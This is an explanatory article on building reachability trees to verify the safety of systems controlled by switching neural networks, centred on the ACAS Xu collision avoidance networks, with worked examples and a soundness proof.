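# Reachability trees for physical systems controlled by switching neural networks

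## Controllers that switch between neural networks

A switching neural network controller steers a physical system with several neural networks, running one at a time. At regular intervals, the active network scores a short list of commands. The controller issues the command with the best score, and that command determines which network runs next. The most studied example is an experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose commands are left and right turns. A wrong turn can cause a collision, so engineers want a proof of safety that covers every starting position in some range, whereas simulations cover only the positions tested. One way to look for such a proof is with a reachability tree, which tracks sets of states forward in time and branches wherever more than one command could have the best score.

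### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system the plant. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the plant's state at time t by a list of real numbers, s(t), which changes continuously. For two aircraft at the same altitude, the state has five entries: two for the other aircraft's position relative to one's own, one for its relative heading, and one for each aircraft's speed. The differential equation s′(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t)) gives the state's rate of change, where u(t) is the command in force at time t.

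The controller is a program that runs once per control period, a fixed time T, and the command stays constant between runs. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the controller samples the state at the start of a period, and the resulting command takes effect at the start of the next, because computation takes time. With T = 1 second, the positions at second 3 determine the turn rate from second 4 to second 5. Other studies use different timing, and a proof for one timing does not automatically hold for another. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) has each command take effect at the moment of sampling. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, uses a period of two seconds.

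Each time the controller runs, a pre-processing step converts the sampled state into the network's inputs, for instance a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates. These inputs then go to a ReLU network, named after the "rectified linear unit", the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each node in a hidden layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies this function to the sum. The output layer does the same but doesn't apply the function.

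Clavière and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. For the inputs 1 and 2, the first hidden node computes −1·1 + 4·2 + 5 = 12 and passes on 12. The second computes 3·1 − 8·2 + 6 = −7 and passes on 0. The output is −0.5·12 + 1·0 + 2 = −4. As long as no hidden node's computed value changes sign, the output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. Each change of sign puts a kink in this function, and a network with hundreds of nodes can have a very large number of linear pieces.

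The network outputs a score for each command on the finite list. Post-processing uses these scores to choose a single command, which makes the network a classifier. In the aircraft networks, post-processing chooses the command with the lowest score. If the scores for left, straight and right are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, the command is "straight". The margin does not affect the command, which would be the same if the score for "straight" were −10.

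A selection rule, which Clavière and colleagues write as λ, assigns a network to each possible previous command. If the last command was a weak left turn, the network for "weak left" runs next. This gives the controller a one-step memory, so it can issue different commands in two encounters with identical positions, headings and speeds if the previous commands differed. A complete description of the system at any moment must therefore include both the plant state and the current command.

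Such a system is a hybrid system, meaning it combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. The aircraft follow smooth curves during a control period, and the turn rate may jump at the end of it. Under mild conditions on f, each starting state leads to exactly one future. But two starting states a foot apart can lie on opposite sides of a line where two scores are equal. They then receive different commands, the next run uses different networks, and the paths may separate permanently. Following a whole set of states through the loop therefore requires handling such lines at every step.

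### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems meant to replace the one that large airliners now carry. Its designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. They computed a score in advance for every command in every situation and stored the scores in a large lookup table. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder.

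There are five commands, which the aviation literature calls advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns run at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns at 3.0. Studies of the closed loop usually model clear of conflict as straight flight. Seven variables select an entry in the table:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's heading
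- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time τ until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous command

Neural networks were introduced to save memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still needed more than 2 GB. They put the practical limit for older certified avionics at about 120 MB. A single network with some 600,000 parameters reproduced the table in 2.4 MB, but evaluating it took fifty times as long as a table lookup, and an encounter with many intruders can require hundreds of evaluations within one second. To save computing time, they divided the data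 by previous command and by τ and trained a small network on each part. Five commands and nine values of τ make 45 networks. Only one of them runs at a time, so the array was slightly faster than the table, but switching between networks makes these controllers hard to verify.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version of the array did about as well as the table it replaced. Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table.

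The 45 networks that verification researchers use differ a little from that description. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total, and that all 45 together need less than 3 MB. The controller picks the command with the lowest score, whereas with the table it picked the highest. Two indices identify a network, the first for the previous command and the second for τ, which takes the values 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For example, N₂,₃ is the network for a previous command of weak left and τ = 5. When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ stays at 0, so the previous command alone selects the network and only five of the 45 are used. Most closed-loop studies keep to this case.

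Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a near mid-air collision, the event to avoid, as a separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. These limits form a flat cylinder around the ownship. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, the cylinder reduces to a circle with a radius of 500 ft, and the system is safe if the intruder can never enter it.

These networks were trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table, according to Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), and Bak and Tran use the word "prototype" in their title. Because parts of the real system were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also released two simplified imitations, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, with their own smaller networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, estimate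 that the state spaces in the current aviation standards are up to four orders of magnitude larger than the tables behind those two imitations. They still treat neural compression as a research problem, because a recent flight management computer offers 512 MB of memory and the thinned-out ACAS Xu table would need at least 4 GiB. A proof of safety for the 45 networks, or a collision found in them, is therefore a result about a benchmark and does not transfer to equipment built to the standards.

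### One step and a whole encounter

Most verification work on these networks concerns single-step properties, which constrain the scores that one network gives over one region of inputs. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten of them. One requires that, if the intruder is close and approaches from the left, the network for equal altitude and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" give "strong right" the lowest score. The ten properties are still a standard test for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) include them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* as 186 separate checks, each with a 116-second limit.

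Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties "only sanity checks", and the third one supports that description. It requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft at 960 ft per second or more. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it, including the five for equal altitude. But the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 ft per second, so at equal altitude the intruder enters the 500 ft circle after about 0.7 seconds at most, while a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by only roughly twelve feet in that time. Every equal-altitude encounter that the property covers therefore ends in a near mid-air collision if the intruder flies straight on, and preventing it would have required action many steps earlier.

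A closed-loop property covers the whole encounter and requires that the aircraft never come too close, whichever state in the starting set they begin from. The effects of successive commands add up. One second of strong turning changes the heading by only three degrees, but ten seconds in the same direction change it by thirty. A weak left followed by a weak right restores the original heading and has almost no net effect. With five commands to choose from at each of twenty one-second steps, there are about 95 trillion command sequences, and the networks determine which of these can occur from which starting states.

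Each command also affects which network produces the next one, and the effect is substantial. Another of the ten properties requires that clear of conflict never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous command. The bias is harmless for a single step, but it can prolong an early turn over a whole encounter. Checking each network in isolation cannot show which network will be running when the aircraft reach a given position. Single-step checks can still form part of a closed-loop proof if the proof connects them through the motion of the aircraft.

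### Reachable sets and how to enclose them

The system's reachable set at a given time is the set of all states it can occupy at that time, given its starting set. If a vehicle starts somewhere between 0 and 100 ft along a road and drives at 50 ft per second, its reachable set after one second is the stretch from 50 to 150 ft. The system is safe if its reachable set contains no unsafe states at any time in the period of interest.

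In general, nobody can compute this set exactly for the aircraft. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable when the plant moves nonlinearly, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Even for a single ReLU network and a single step, Katz and colleagues proved the corresponding question NP-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. For the vehicle on the road, the stretch from 40 to 160 ft is one such set. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the real system cannot reach one. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because those states may all be unreachable.

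A verification method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe. It is sound to declare a system safe when an over-approximation of the reachable states stays outside the collision circle. A million simulations without a collision are not enough, because the next simulation might contain one. A method is complete if it always reaches a verdict, and so proves every safe system safe. Trying all twelve states of a simple traffic light is complete, but over-approximation generally is not, because it can fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

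Completeness in theory may also help little in practice. The Reluplex procedure of Katz and colleagues is sound and complete for single-step properties, but their implementation timed out entirely on one of the ten properties and on four of the 45 networks for another. They add that rounding errors keep the implementation from being strictly sound.

A verifier must also represent an infinite set with finitely many numbers. The simplest representation is a box, which gives each variable its own interval. In an example from Clavière and colleagues, the intruder is 0 to 20 ft to the left and 8,000 to 8,500 ft ahead, with a relative heading between 3.10 and 3.14 radians and both speeds fixed. Boxes require little computation, but they cannot express a relation between variables. Suppose an aircraft flies for one second at an unknown speed between 600 and 700 ft per second. Its distance in feet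 equals its speed in feet per second, so the possible pairs form a diagonal line. The smallest box around that line also includes impossible cases, such as an aircraft that flew at 700 ft per second but covered only 600 ft.

A star set can describe the diagonal exactly. It has a centre c and directions v₁, …, vₘ, and it contains all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose weights α satisfy a list of linear constraints. For the aircraft, the centre is (600, 600), the only direction is (1, 1), and the constraint is 0 ≤ α ≤ 100. Bak and Tran call this representation an AH-polytope. Multiplying a star set by a matrix and adding a vector changes only the centre and the directions, and cutting it with a plane only adds a constraint, so both operations are exact. *NNV* (2020), which describes the verification tool of that name, notes another advantage for control loops with a linear plant. The plant state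 and the control input are written in terms of the same weights, so the computation preserves the relation between them.

A ReLU node is harder to handle with star sets because it treats positive and negative values differently. The exact method splits the star in two at zero, so the number of stars can double at every node. The approximate method continues with one larger star. For a single ReLU network, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) classifies the exact method as sound and complete, and the approximate method as sound but not complete.

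## How the tree is built, with a worked example

Each node of a reachability tree pairs a set of plant states with one command, at one control step. To grow the tree from a node, a verifier computes where the plant can be one period later and which commands the network could issue for the states in the node. It creates one child for each of those commands, then repeats the process for every new node until the tree covers the time of interest. The steps are simplest in the procedure of Clavière and colleagues, which uses boxes as its sets.

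### Expanding one node

The example node is the head-on encounter from the previous section. The intruder is 0 to 20 ft to the left of the ownship and 8,000 to 8,500 ft ahead, its relative heading is between 3.10 and 3.14 radians, and the command is "clear of conflict". The ownship flies at 700 ft per second and the intruder at 600.

The verifier first computes a box that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period, and a tighter box that contains every state it can be in at the end. In straight flight, the model of Clavière and colleagues gives the intruder's motion relative to the ownship as x′ = −v_int · sin ψ and y′ = v_int · cos ψ − v_own, where x is the distance to the right, y is the distance ahead, ψ is the relative heading, and v_int and v_own are the speeds of the intruder and the ownship. For the headings in this node, the intruder drifts 1 to 25 ft to the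 left in one second and comes about 1,300 ft closer. At the end of the second, it is therefore up to 45 ft to the left and roughly 6,700 to 7,200 ft ahead. The box for the whole second must cover 6,700 to 8,500 ft ahead.

Only the larger box can rule out a collision during the period. At these speeds, an intruder that is 650 ft ahead at one sampling instant is 650 ft behind at the next. Both positions are outside the 500 ft circle, but the intruder has flown through it in between. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier closed-loop analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer as not fully sound because it examined the reachable states only at separate instants.

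Simple arithmetic is enough to find the boxes for straight flight. For general differential equations, Clavière and colleagues use validated simulation, which is numerical integration with guaranteed error bounds. It usually has two stages. In the first, the program proposes a box and computes every rate of change possible inside it. It then checks that the starting box, moving at any of those rates for up to the full duration, stays within the proposed box. If so, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that no solution leaves the proposed box during that time. In the second, the program applies a standard integration formula such as Euler's or Runge–Kutta and adds a bound on the formula's error. This gives the tighter box for the end of that time.

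A single box for a whole period can be very loose, so Clavière and colleagues divide each period into ten steps of 0.1 seconds and compute a box for each. In the head-on example, this replaces one box 1,800 ft long with ten boxes, each about 630 ft long.

In the controller step, the selection rule λ picks the network for the node's command, which is "clear of conflict". The network takes a distance and an angle as inputs, and the verifier computes bounds on both from the box at the start of the period. The distance is between 8,000 and 8,501 ft, and the intruder's bearing is at most 0.0025 radians to the left of straight ahead. The heading and the two speeds are unchanged except for the rescaling applied to all inputs.

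The verifier then pushes these intervals through the network, layer by layer. In the small network from the previous section, the hidden nodes compute −a + 4b + 5 and 3a − 8b + 6 for inputs a and b. The output is −0.5 times the first hidden value, plus the second, plus 2. Suppose a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 1 and 2. The first hidden node then lies between 7 and 13. The second lies between −10 and 4 before the ReLU, and between 0 and 4 after it. The output therefore lies between −6.5 + 0 + 2 = −4.5 and −3.5 + 4 + 2 = 2.5.

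In this case the network does produce both extreme values. In a network with 300 hidden nodes, plain interval arithmetic gives bounds far wider than the real range, because it does not account for the nodes' shared dependence on the same few inputs. Clavière and colleagues therefore use ReluVal, which also carries formulas in terms of the inputs from layer to layer and so preserves some of this dependence. A summary published the following year, *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d’un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2021), names DeepPoly as an alternative. The rest of the procedure is the same for any tool that returns guaranteed bounds on every score.

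A new command takes effect only at the end of the period, so the ownship in the example flies straight during the first second whatever command the network outputs. All children of a node therefore have the same end-of-period box and differ only in their commands. If commands took effect at once, as in the model of Bak and Tran, each possible command would move the aircraft differently during the period, and the verifier would have to compute a separate box for each child.

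### Which commands stay possible

The network now outputs an interval for each command instead of a single number. Clavière and colleagues apply interval arithmetic to the post-processing as well, so for a controller that chooses the lowest score, the verifier drops a command only if its lower bound is above another command's upper bound.

Suppose the head-on node gave these score intervals:

| Command | Lower bound | Upper bound | Kept? |
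|---|---|---|---|
| clear of conflict | 0.10 | 0.30 | yes |
| weak left | 0.25 | 0.40 | yes |
| weak right | 0.28 | 0.45 | yes |
| strong left | 0.35 | 0.50 | no |
| strong right | 0.32 | 0.60 | no |

Clear of conflict never scores above 0.30 and the strong turns never score below 0.32, so neither strong turn can have the lowest score for any state in the node. Weak left might have the lowest score, for example if it scored 0.25 in a state where clear of conflict scored 0.30. The node therefore gets three children.

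The verifier only has to find the smallest upper bound, here 0.30, and keep every command whose lower bound is no greater. The command with the smallest upper bound always passes this test, so every node has at least one child. If another command's lower bound equals the smallest upper bound, the two scores might tie, so the verifier keeps both commands regardless of how the real controller breaks ties.

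The rule keeps every command that a real state in the node would trigger, but it can also keep commands that no real state would trigger. Suppose one command's score is t, which ranges from 0 to 1 across the node, and another's is always t + 0.1. Their intervals, [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1], overlap, so the rule keeps both commands. The first score is lower in every state, so the child for the second command is a spurious branch.

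A verifier can also check directly whether the network can ever give a particular command the lowest score. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) uses the tool nnenum to determine the possible commands. The tool starts with a fast over-approximation of the network's outputs. If that is inconclusive, it splits the set at individual ReLU nodes and continues to an exact analysis if necessary. This can remove spurious branches that the interval rule keeps, but it requires more computation at each node of the tree.

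Even a perfect answer to that question would leave another source of error, because each child receives the whole end-of-period box, including states whose predecessors would have triggered a different command. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), also by Julian and Kochenderfer, makes the same simplification explicit. It divides the state space into cells, finds the set of actions that the network could choose somewhere in each cell, and assumes that any of these actions can occur at any point in the cell. Clavière and colleagues compute the possible commands only for boxes that the system may reach, rather than for the entire state space in advance.

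### The complete procedure

For a node with set S and command u at step j, with control period T, the expansion looks like this:

```
expand(S, u, j):
    P  = box for all plant states from time jT to (j+1)T, under u
    S' = box for the plant states at time (j+1)T, under u
    if P contains an unsafe state:
        mark the result as inconclusive

    N  = λ(u)                        # network for command u
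    X  = bounds on N's inputs, computed from S
    lo, hi = bounds on N's scores over X
    m  = smallest value in hi

    for each command c with lo[c] ≤ m:
        add the child (S', c, j+1)
```

The inputs X are computed from S, the box at the start of the period, while the children receive S', the box at the end. This difference is the one-period delay, so computing X from S' would mean verifying a different controller.

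The verifier applies this procedure to all nodes at step 0, then to all nodes at step 1, and so on. It usually starts from many initial nodes. In the aircraft study, the intruder first appears somewhere on a circle around the ownship, at the limit of the ownship's sensors. Any single box that contains the circle also contains its centre, where the two aircraft collide, so verification starting from that box would fail immediately. Clavière and colleagues therefore divide the circle into short arcs, divide the range of possible headings for each arc, and enclose each piece in its own box. Each box starts its own tree, and separate processors can build the trees in parallel.

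The verification problem also includes a set of target states in which the encounter is over because the intruder is out of sensor range again. The verifier stops expanding a node once its entire box lies in the target set, but continues if the box lies only partly inside. It returns "safe" if no box for any period contains an unsafe state and all remaining nodes reach the target set within the time limit, which is 20 seconds for the aircraft. It therefore does not return "safe" for a tree that avoids every collision but still has an intruder within range after 20 seconds. The verifier checks for target states only at the end of each period, so it would miss the departure of an intruder that leaves sensor range and returns within one second.

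In the worst case, each level of the tree has five times as many nodes as the one before. Clavière and colleagues limit this growth by merging nodes that have the same command. Tight score bounds also help, because every command the verifier drops removes a child and all its descendants. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022) later compared verification tools in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques*. They attribute one tool's better result on a collision avoidance problem to this effect, because its greater precision prevented a combinatorial explosion in the number of paths.

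### Symbolic sets and execution trees

Clavière and colleagues call a box paired with a command a symbolic state, and a collection of such pairs a symbolic set. Their program computes one symbolic set for each control step. These sets are the levels of the tree, though the researchers do not use the word "tree". To decide whether the system is safe, the program needs only the boxes on each level, so it does not have to record which node produced which.

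Verse, a Python library for verifying systems of several interacting vehicles, also stores the connections. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an "execution tree" whose vertices each hold a set of states and a mode, which is the discrete part of the system's state. The program keeps a queue of vertices. It takes the first one, tests which mode changes are possible from its set of states, adds a child for each, and puts the children at the end of the queue. The tree therefore grows level by level, up to a chosen depth. Users can save the finished tree and trace the sequence of modes that led to an unsafe set. Puthumanaillam and colleagues write that Verse "constructs a decision tree".

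In Verse, ordinary if-statements in the vehicle's decision code set the conditions for changing mode. Each if-statement defines a region of states, called a guard, and only the part of the set inside the guard passes to the child. A neural network has no such if-statements, so Puthumanaillam and colleagues use nnenum to determine the possible commands from the aircraft networks. Their loop then adds a queue entry for each combination of commands that nnenum allows for the two aircraft.

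The timing also differs in *Verse*, where each edge of the tree stands for a fixed stretch of continuous motion followed by an instantaneous mode change (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026). The guard reads the state at the moment of the change, and the new mode applies immediately, so a model with a one-period delay would have to store the waiting command as part of the mode. A Verse transition must also change the mode, whereas a sampled controller often repeats its last command. Li and colleagues suggest that the modeller can either hide the sampling inside the continuous motion or add a variable that alternates at every sample.

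### A vehicle approaching a wall

A system with one state variable can be worked through by hand. A vehicle is at distance x from a wall. The command "advance" lowers x at constant speed, by 1 per period, and "hold" leaves x unchanged. The period is 1, the first command is "advance", and x starts somewhere in [4.5, 5.5].

The controller has two networks. Network A runs after "advance", and network H runs after "hold". Their scores are:

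| Network | Score of "advance" | Score of "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(3 − x) | ReLU(x − 3) |
| H | ReLU(4 − x) | ReLU(x − 4) |

The controller chooses the command with the lowest score, and chooses "hold" if the scores tie. Beyond a distance of 3, network A gives "advance" a score of 0 and "hold" a positive score, so the vehicle keeps advancing. At 3 or less, it holds. Network H works the same way with a threshold of 4, so a vehicle that is holding starts moving again only if it is more than 4 away. As in the aircraft system, a command takes effect one period after the sample that led to it.

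The following table gives the tree for a single initial box:

| Time | Command | x | Network | Score of "advance" | Score of "hold" | Next commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | advance | [4.5, 5.5] | A | 0 | [1.5, 2.5] | advance |
| 1 | advance | [3.5, 4.5] | A | 0 | [0.5, 1.5] | advance |
| 2 | advance | [2.5, 3.5] | A | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | advance, hold |
| 3 | advance | [1.5, 2.5] | A | [0.5, 1.5] | 0 | hold |
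| 3 | hold | [1.5, 2.5] | H | [1.5, 2.5] | 0 | hold |
| 4 | hold | [0.5, 1.5] | H | [2.5, 3.5] | 0 | hold |
| 4 | hold | [1.5, 2.5] | H | [1.5, 2.5] | 0 | hold |

At times 0 and 1, the upper bound for "advance" is 0 and the lower bound for "hold" is positive, so the verifier drops "hold". At time 2, the two intervals are identical, so the verifier keeps both commands. Because of the delay, the vehicle still advances from time 2 to time 3 in either case, so the two nodes at time 3 have the same box, [1.5, 2.5]. The vehicle then advances for another period in one branch and stays where it is in the other. From time 4 onwards, the vehicle holds in both branches, and each later node repeats its parent. The tree ends with x in [0.5, 2.5].

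The real system ends in a smaller set. A vehicle that starts at 5 or less is at 3 or less at time 2, so it receives "hold" for time 3 and stops between 1.5 and 2. A vehicle that starts above 5 receives one more "advance" and stops above 1 but no higher than 1.5. The true final set is therefore (1, 2].

The verifier in this example computes the plant's motion and the bounds on each score exactly, and some starting positions do lead to each of the two branches at time 3. The excess comes entirely from copying the whole box to both children. To reach 0.5, a vehicle would have to be at 2.5 at time 2 and then receive "advance", but at 2.5 network A gives "hold" the lower score. If the verifier cut the box at 3 before making the children, it would send [2.5, 3] to "hold" and [3, 3.5] to "advance", and the tree would end with [1, 2]. That cut is easy with one variable and a known threshold, but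 in the aircraft networks the border between two commands is a surface with many flat pieces in a space of five inputs, and boxes cannot match its shape.

The example also shows why each node stores its command. At time 1, x is in [3.5, 4.5] and the command is "advance", so only network A can run. If the node did not store the command, the verifier would also have to run network H, whose threshold of 4 lies inside the box. Both commands would then be possible at time 1, and the tree would gain a branch in which the vehicle stops one period too early.

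The delay matters even more because it brings every vehicle one unit closer to the wall. If commands took effect at once, a vehicle at 3 or less at time 2 would stop there, and the true final set would be (2, 3]. A distance of 1.5, for example, is reachable only with the delay.

### Four unsafe sets

Whether the tree proves safety depends on the unsafe set and on how finely the verifier divides the starting positions. The verifier grows a separate tree for each piece, a method Clavière and colleagues call split refinement. The table compares four unsafe sets, with the initial box left whole, split into halves and split into quarters.

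| Unsafe set | Is the system safe? | One box | Two halves | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x at most 0.4 | yes | proved safe | proved safe | proved safe |
| x at most 0.7 | yes | inconclusive | inconclusive | proved safe |
| x at most 1 | yes | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| x at most 1.2 | no | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

For "x at most 0.4", the first tree is enough. Its lowest value of x is 0.5, and the vehicle never moves away from the wall, so no box for any period reaches 0.4. The tree contains many states that the real vehicle cannot reach, but none of them is unsafe.

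For "x at most 0.7", the single box fails because it reaches down to 0.5. Cutting it into [4.5, 5] and [5, 5.5] does not help. At time 2, the lower half becomes [2.5, 3]. Every vehicle in it should hold, including one at exactly 3, because ties go to "hold". But the score of "advance" lies in [0, 0.5] and the score of "hold" is 0. The verifier keeps "advance" because the upper bound for "hold" is not strictly below the lower bound for "advance"; both are 0. This spurious branch ends in [0.5, 1], which again reaches down to 0.5.

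When the initial interval is split into quarters, the lowest quarter, [4.5, 4.75], becomes [2.5, 2.75] at time 2. "Advance" now scores at least 0.25 and "hold" scores 0, so the verifier drops "advance", and these vehicles stop at 1.5 or more. The next quarter, [4.75, 5], still includes the tie at 3 and produces a spurious branch, but that branch ends in [0.75, 1]. The two upper quarters never go below 1. The lowest value in all four trees is 0.75, which proves the system safe with respect to this unsafe set.

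The position of the cuts matters as well as their number. Cutting into thirds works better than cutting into quarters, giving a lowest value of about 0.83. The critical starting position, 5, is at the centre of the middle third, so that piece extends only a sixth of a unit below it. With quarters, 5 is at the edge of a box that extends a quarter of a unit below it. In either case, smaller pieces bring the lowest value closer to 1, so the verifier can prove safety for any limit below 1 if it cuts finely enough.

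With a limit of exactly 1, the result is inconclusive no matter how the verifier divides the starting positions. The real vehicle never reaches 1, although it can come arbitrarily close. For example, a start at 5.001 ends at 1.001. The verifier divides the starting positions into closed boxes, meaning boxes that include their end points, and at least one of them contains 5. A vehicle starting at 5 is at exactly 3 at time 2, and both of its scores are 0. Both score intervals for that box therefore contain 0, so neither can lie entirely below the other, and the verifier keeps both commands. The branch for "advance" then contains the position 2 at time 3 and the unsafe position 1 at time 4.

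Adding a rule to the verifier that "hold" wins ties would remove the spurious branch for a box that ends at 5, but not for one that extends past 5. Vehicles that start just above 5 do receive the extra "advance", and if finitely many closed boxes cover them, one of those boxes also contains 5. The verifier copies that whole box to the "advance" child, including the one vehicle that should have held, and the branch reaches 1 again.

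For "x at most 1.2", the system really is unsafe. A vehicle that starts at 5.1 is at 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1 at the next three samples. At 3.1, network A still chooses "advance", which takes effect at time 3, and the vehicle stops at 1.1. The tree gives the same result for a limit of 1, even though the system is safe in that case.

Even a box that lies entirely in the unsafe set does not show that the system is unsafe. With four quarters and a limit of 1, the spurious branch from [4.75, 5] ends in [0.75, 1], where every state is unsafe, but no real vehicle takes that branch. Showing that the limit of 1.2 fails requires running the actual controller from a starting position such as 5.1 and observing where the vehicle stops. Clavière and colleagues propose adding a search for such unsafe runs to their method when the tree does not prove safety.

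## What can be proved about the tree

A tree whose boxes contain no unsafe states is a proof of safety only if the boxes contain every state the system can reach. Clavière and colleagues prove that the boxes do, until the system terminates by entering the set of target states.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem applies to every run of the system that starts in the initial set. At any time within the horizon before such a run terminates, one of the tree's boxes contains the plant state and carries the command in force at that time.

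The first part of the proof covers the sampling instants 0, T, 2T and so on, by induction over the control steps. At time 0 the claim holds because the initial boxes cover the whole initial set. Suppose it holds at step j, and consider a run that has not terminated by time (j+1)T. At time jT, the run is in some state s under some command u, and the tree has a node (S, u) with s in S. The verifier stops expanding a node only if the entire node lies in the target set. Since s is outside the target set, the verifier expands this node.

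One of the resulting children must match the run in both state and command. All children receive the box S′, which encloses every end-of-period state that the plant can reach from S under u, so S′ contains the run's next state. For the command, the selection rule gives the same network in the tree as in the real system, because both use u. Let c be the command that this network chooses at s, and let d be any command on the list. The controller picks the lowest score, so

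lo[c] ≤ score of c at s ≤ score of d at s ≤ hi[d].

The lower bound of c is therefore no greater than any upper bound, so the verifier keeps c. The child (S′, c) contains the run at time (j+1)T, which completes the induction.

The second part covers the times between samples. The first part shows that the run begins each period inside some node (S, u). The command stays constant during the period, so the box P for the whole period contains every state the run passes through.

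The proof requires only that each real run has a matching branch, so spurious branches and oversized boxes can prevent a proof of safety but cannot produce a false one. Merging is sound for the same reason. When a level of the tree has too many nodes, Clavière and colleagues take the two nodes with the same command whose boxes have the closest centres, and replace them with one node whose box is the smallest that contains both. Every state in the old nodes is still in a node with the right command, so the induction still holds. It would fail if the merged nodes had different commands, because the new node could carry only one command and the tree would omit runs that follow the other. The limit on the number of nodes per level must therefore be at least the number of commands, which is five for the aircraft. With such a limit, computing time grows linearly with the number of steps instead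 of exponentially, as long as the time for each enclosure is bounded.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the plant enclosures and the score bounds are correct. If a programming error makes either too small, the theorem does not apply. The score bounds must also cover the pre-processing and the post-processing. For the plant, Clavière and colleagues assume that f is continuous in time and in the command, and that its slope with respect to the state is bounded. These conditions guarantee that each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

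Score bounds usually describe the network in exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that bounds on the exact network can fail for the deployed one, whose output depends on the number format and the order of additions. If two scores are nearly equal, rounding could trigger a command that the verifier has ruled out.

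The theorem also applies only to the model. In the aircraft model, the intruder never turns, both speeds are constant, and the controller reads the exact state. The ownship takes up a new turn rate instantly, which Clavière and colleagues concede is "not quite realistic". A real encounter that departs from these assumptions may follow a path that is not in the tree. Some departures are easy to include. For a sensor error of up to 50 ft, the verifier could widen the position intervals by 50 ft on each side before computing the network's inputs. The wider inputs give wider score intervals, so the tree may gain branches.

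### When a finished tree proves safety

A finished tree can support two guarantees. The first is that no run reaches an unsafe state before it terminates or the horizon ends, whichever comes first. This holds if every box for every period is disjoint from the unsafe set. The second is safety until the end of the mission, which also requires every branch to reach, within the horizon, a node that lies entirely in the target set.

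A harmless encounter can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the intruder appears 8,000 ft directly to the right of the ownship, on a heading 10 degrees to the left of the ownship's. If both aircraft fly straight at the speeds of the head-on example, they never come closer than about 5,800 ft. But the intruder stays in range for 73 seconds, and with a 20-second horizon the tree can prove safety for only the first 20. A proof for the whole encounter would need a longer horizon.

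Even the stronger guarantee covers only one encounter. If the intruder returns, the proof applies again only if the new encounter begins in the initial set, which requires "clear of conflict" as the first command.

Because the verifier tests for termination only at the end of each period, it may keep following runs that have already ended. This cannot cause a false proof, but the extra boxes may touch the unsafe set and make the result inconclusive. Clavière and colleagues expect this to cause little trouble if the system tends to stay in the target set after entering it.

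Testing for unsafe states only at the sampling instants, however, can make a proof false, because it can miss an unsafe state. As in the head-on example, an intruder can cross the collision circle between two samples. If it passes 400 ft from the ownship at the same closing speed of 1,300 ft per second, it spends only 0.46 seconds inside the circle. With one sample per second, more than half of such crossings fall entirely between two samples. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that must stay inside a corridor and is inside at every sample, but briefly leaves in between.

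A verifier could still work from samples alone if it enlarged the unsafe set. Every instant is at most half a second from a sample, and the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 650 ft in that time. A separation of at least 1,150 ft at every sample therefore rules out a collision at any time. But many safe encounters would fail this test, such as any in which the aircraft pass 800 ft apart and a sample falls near the closest point.

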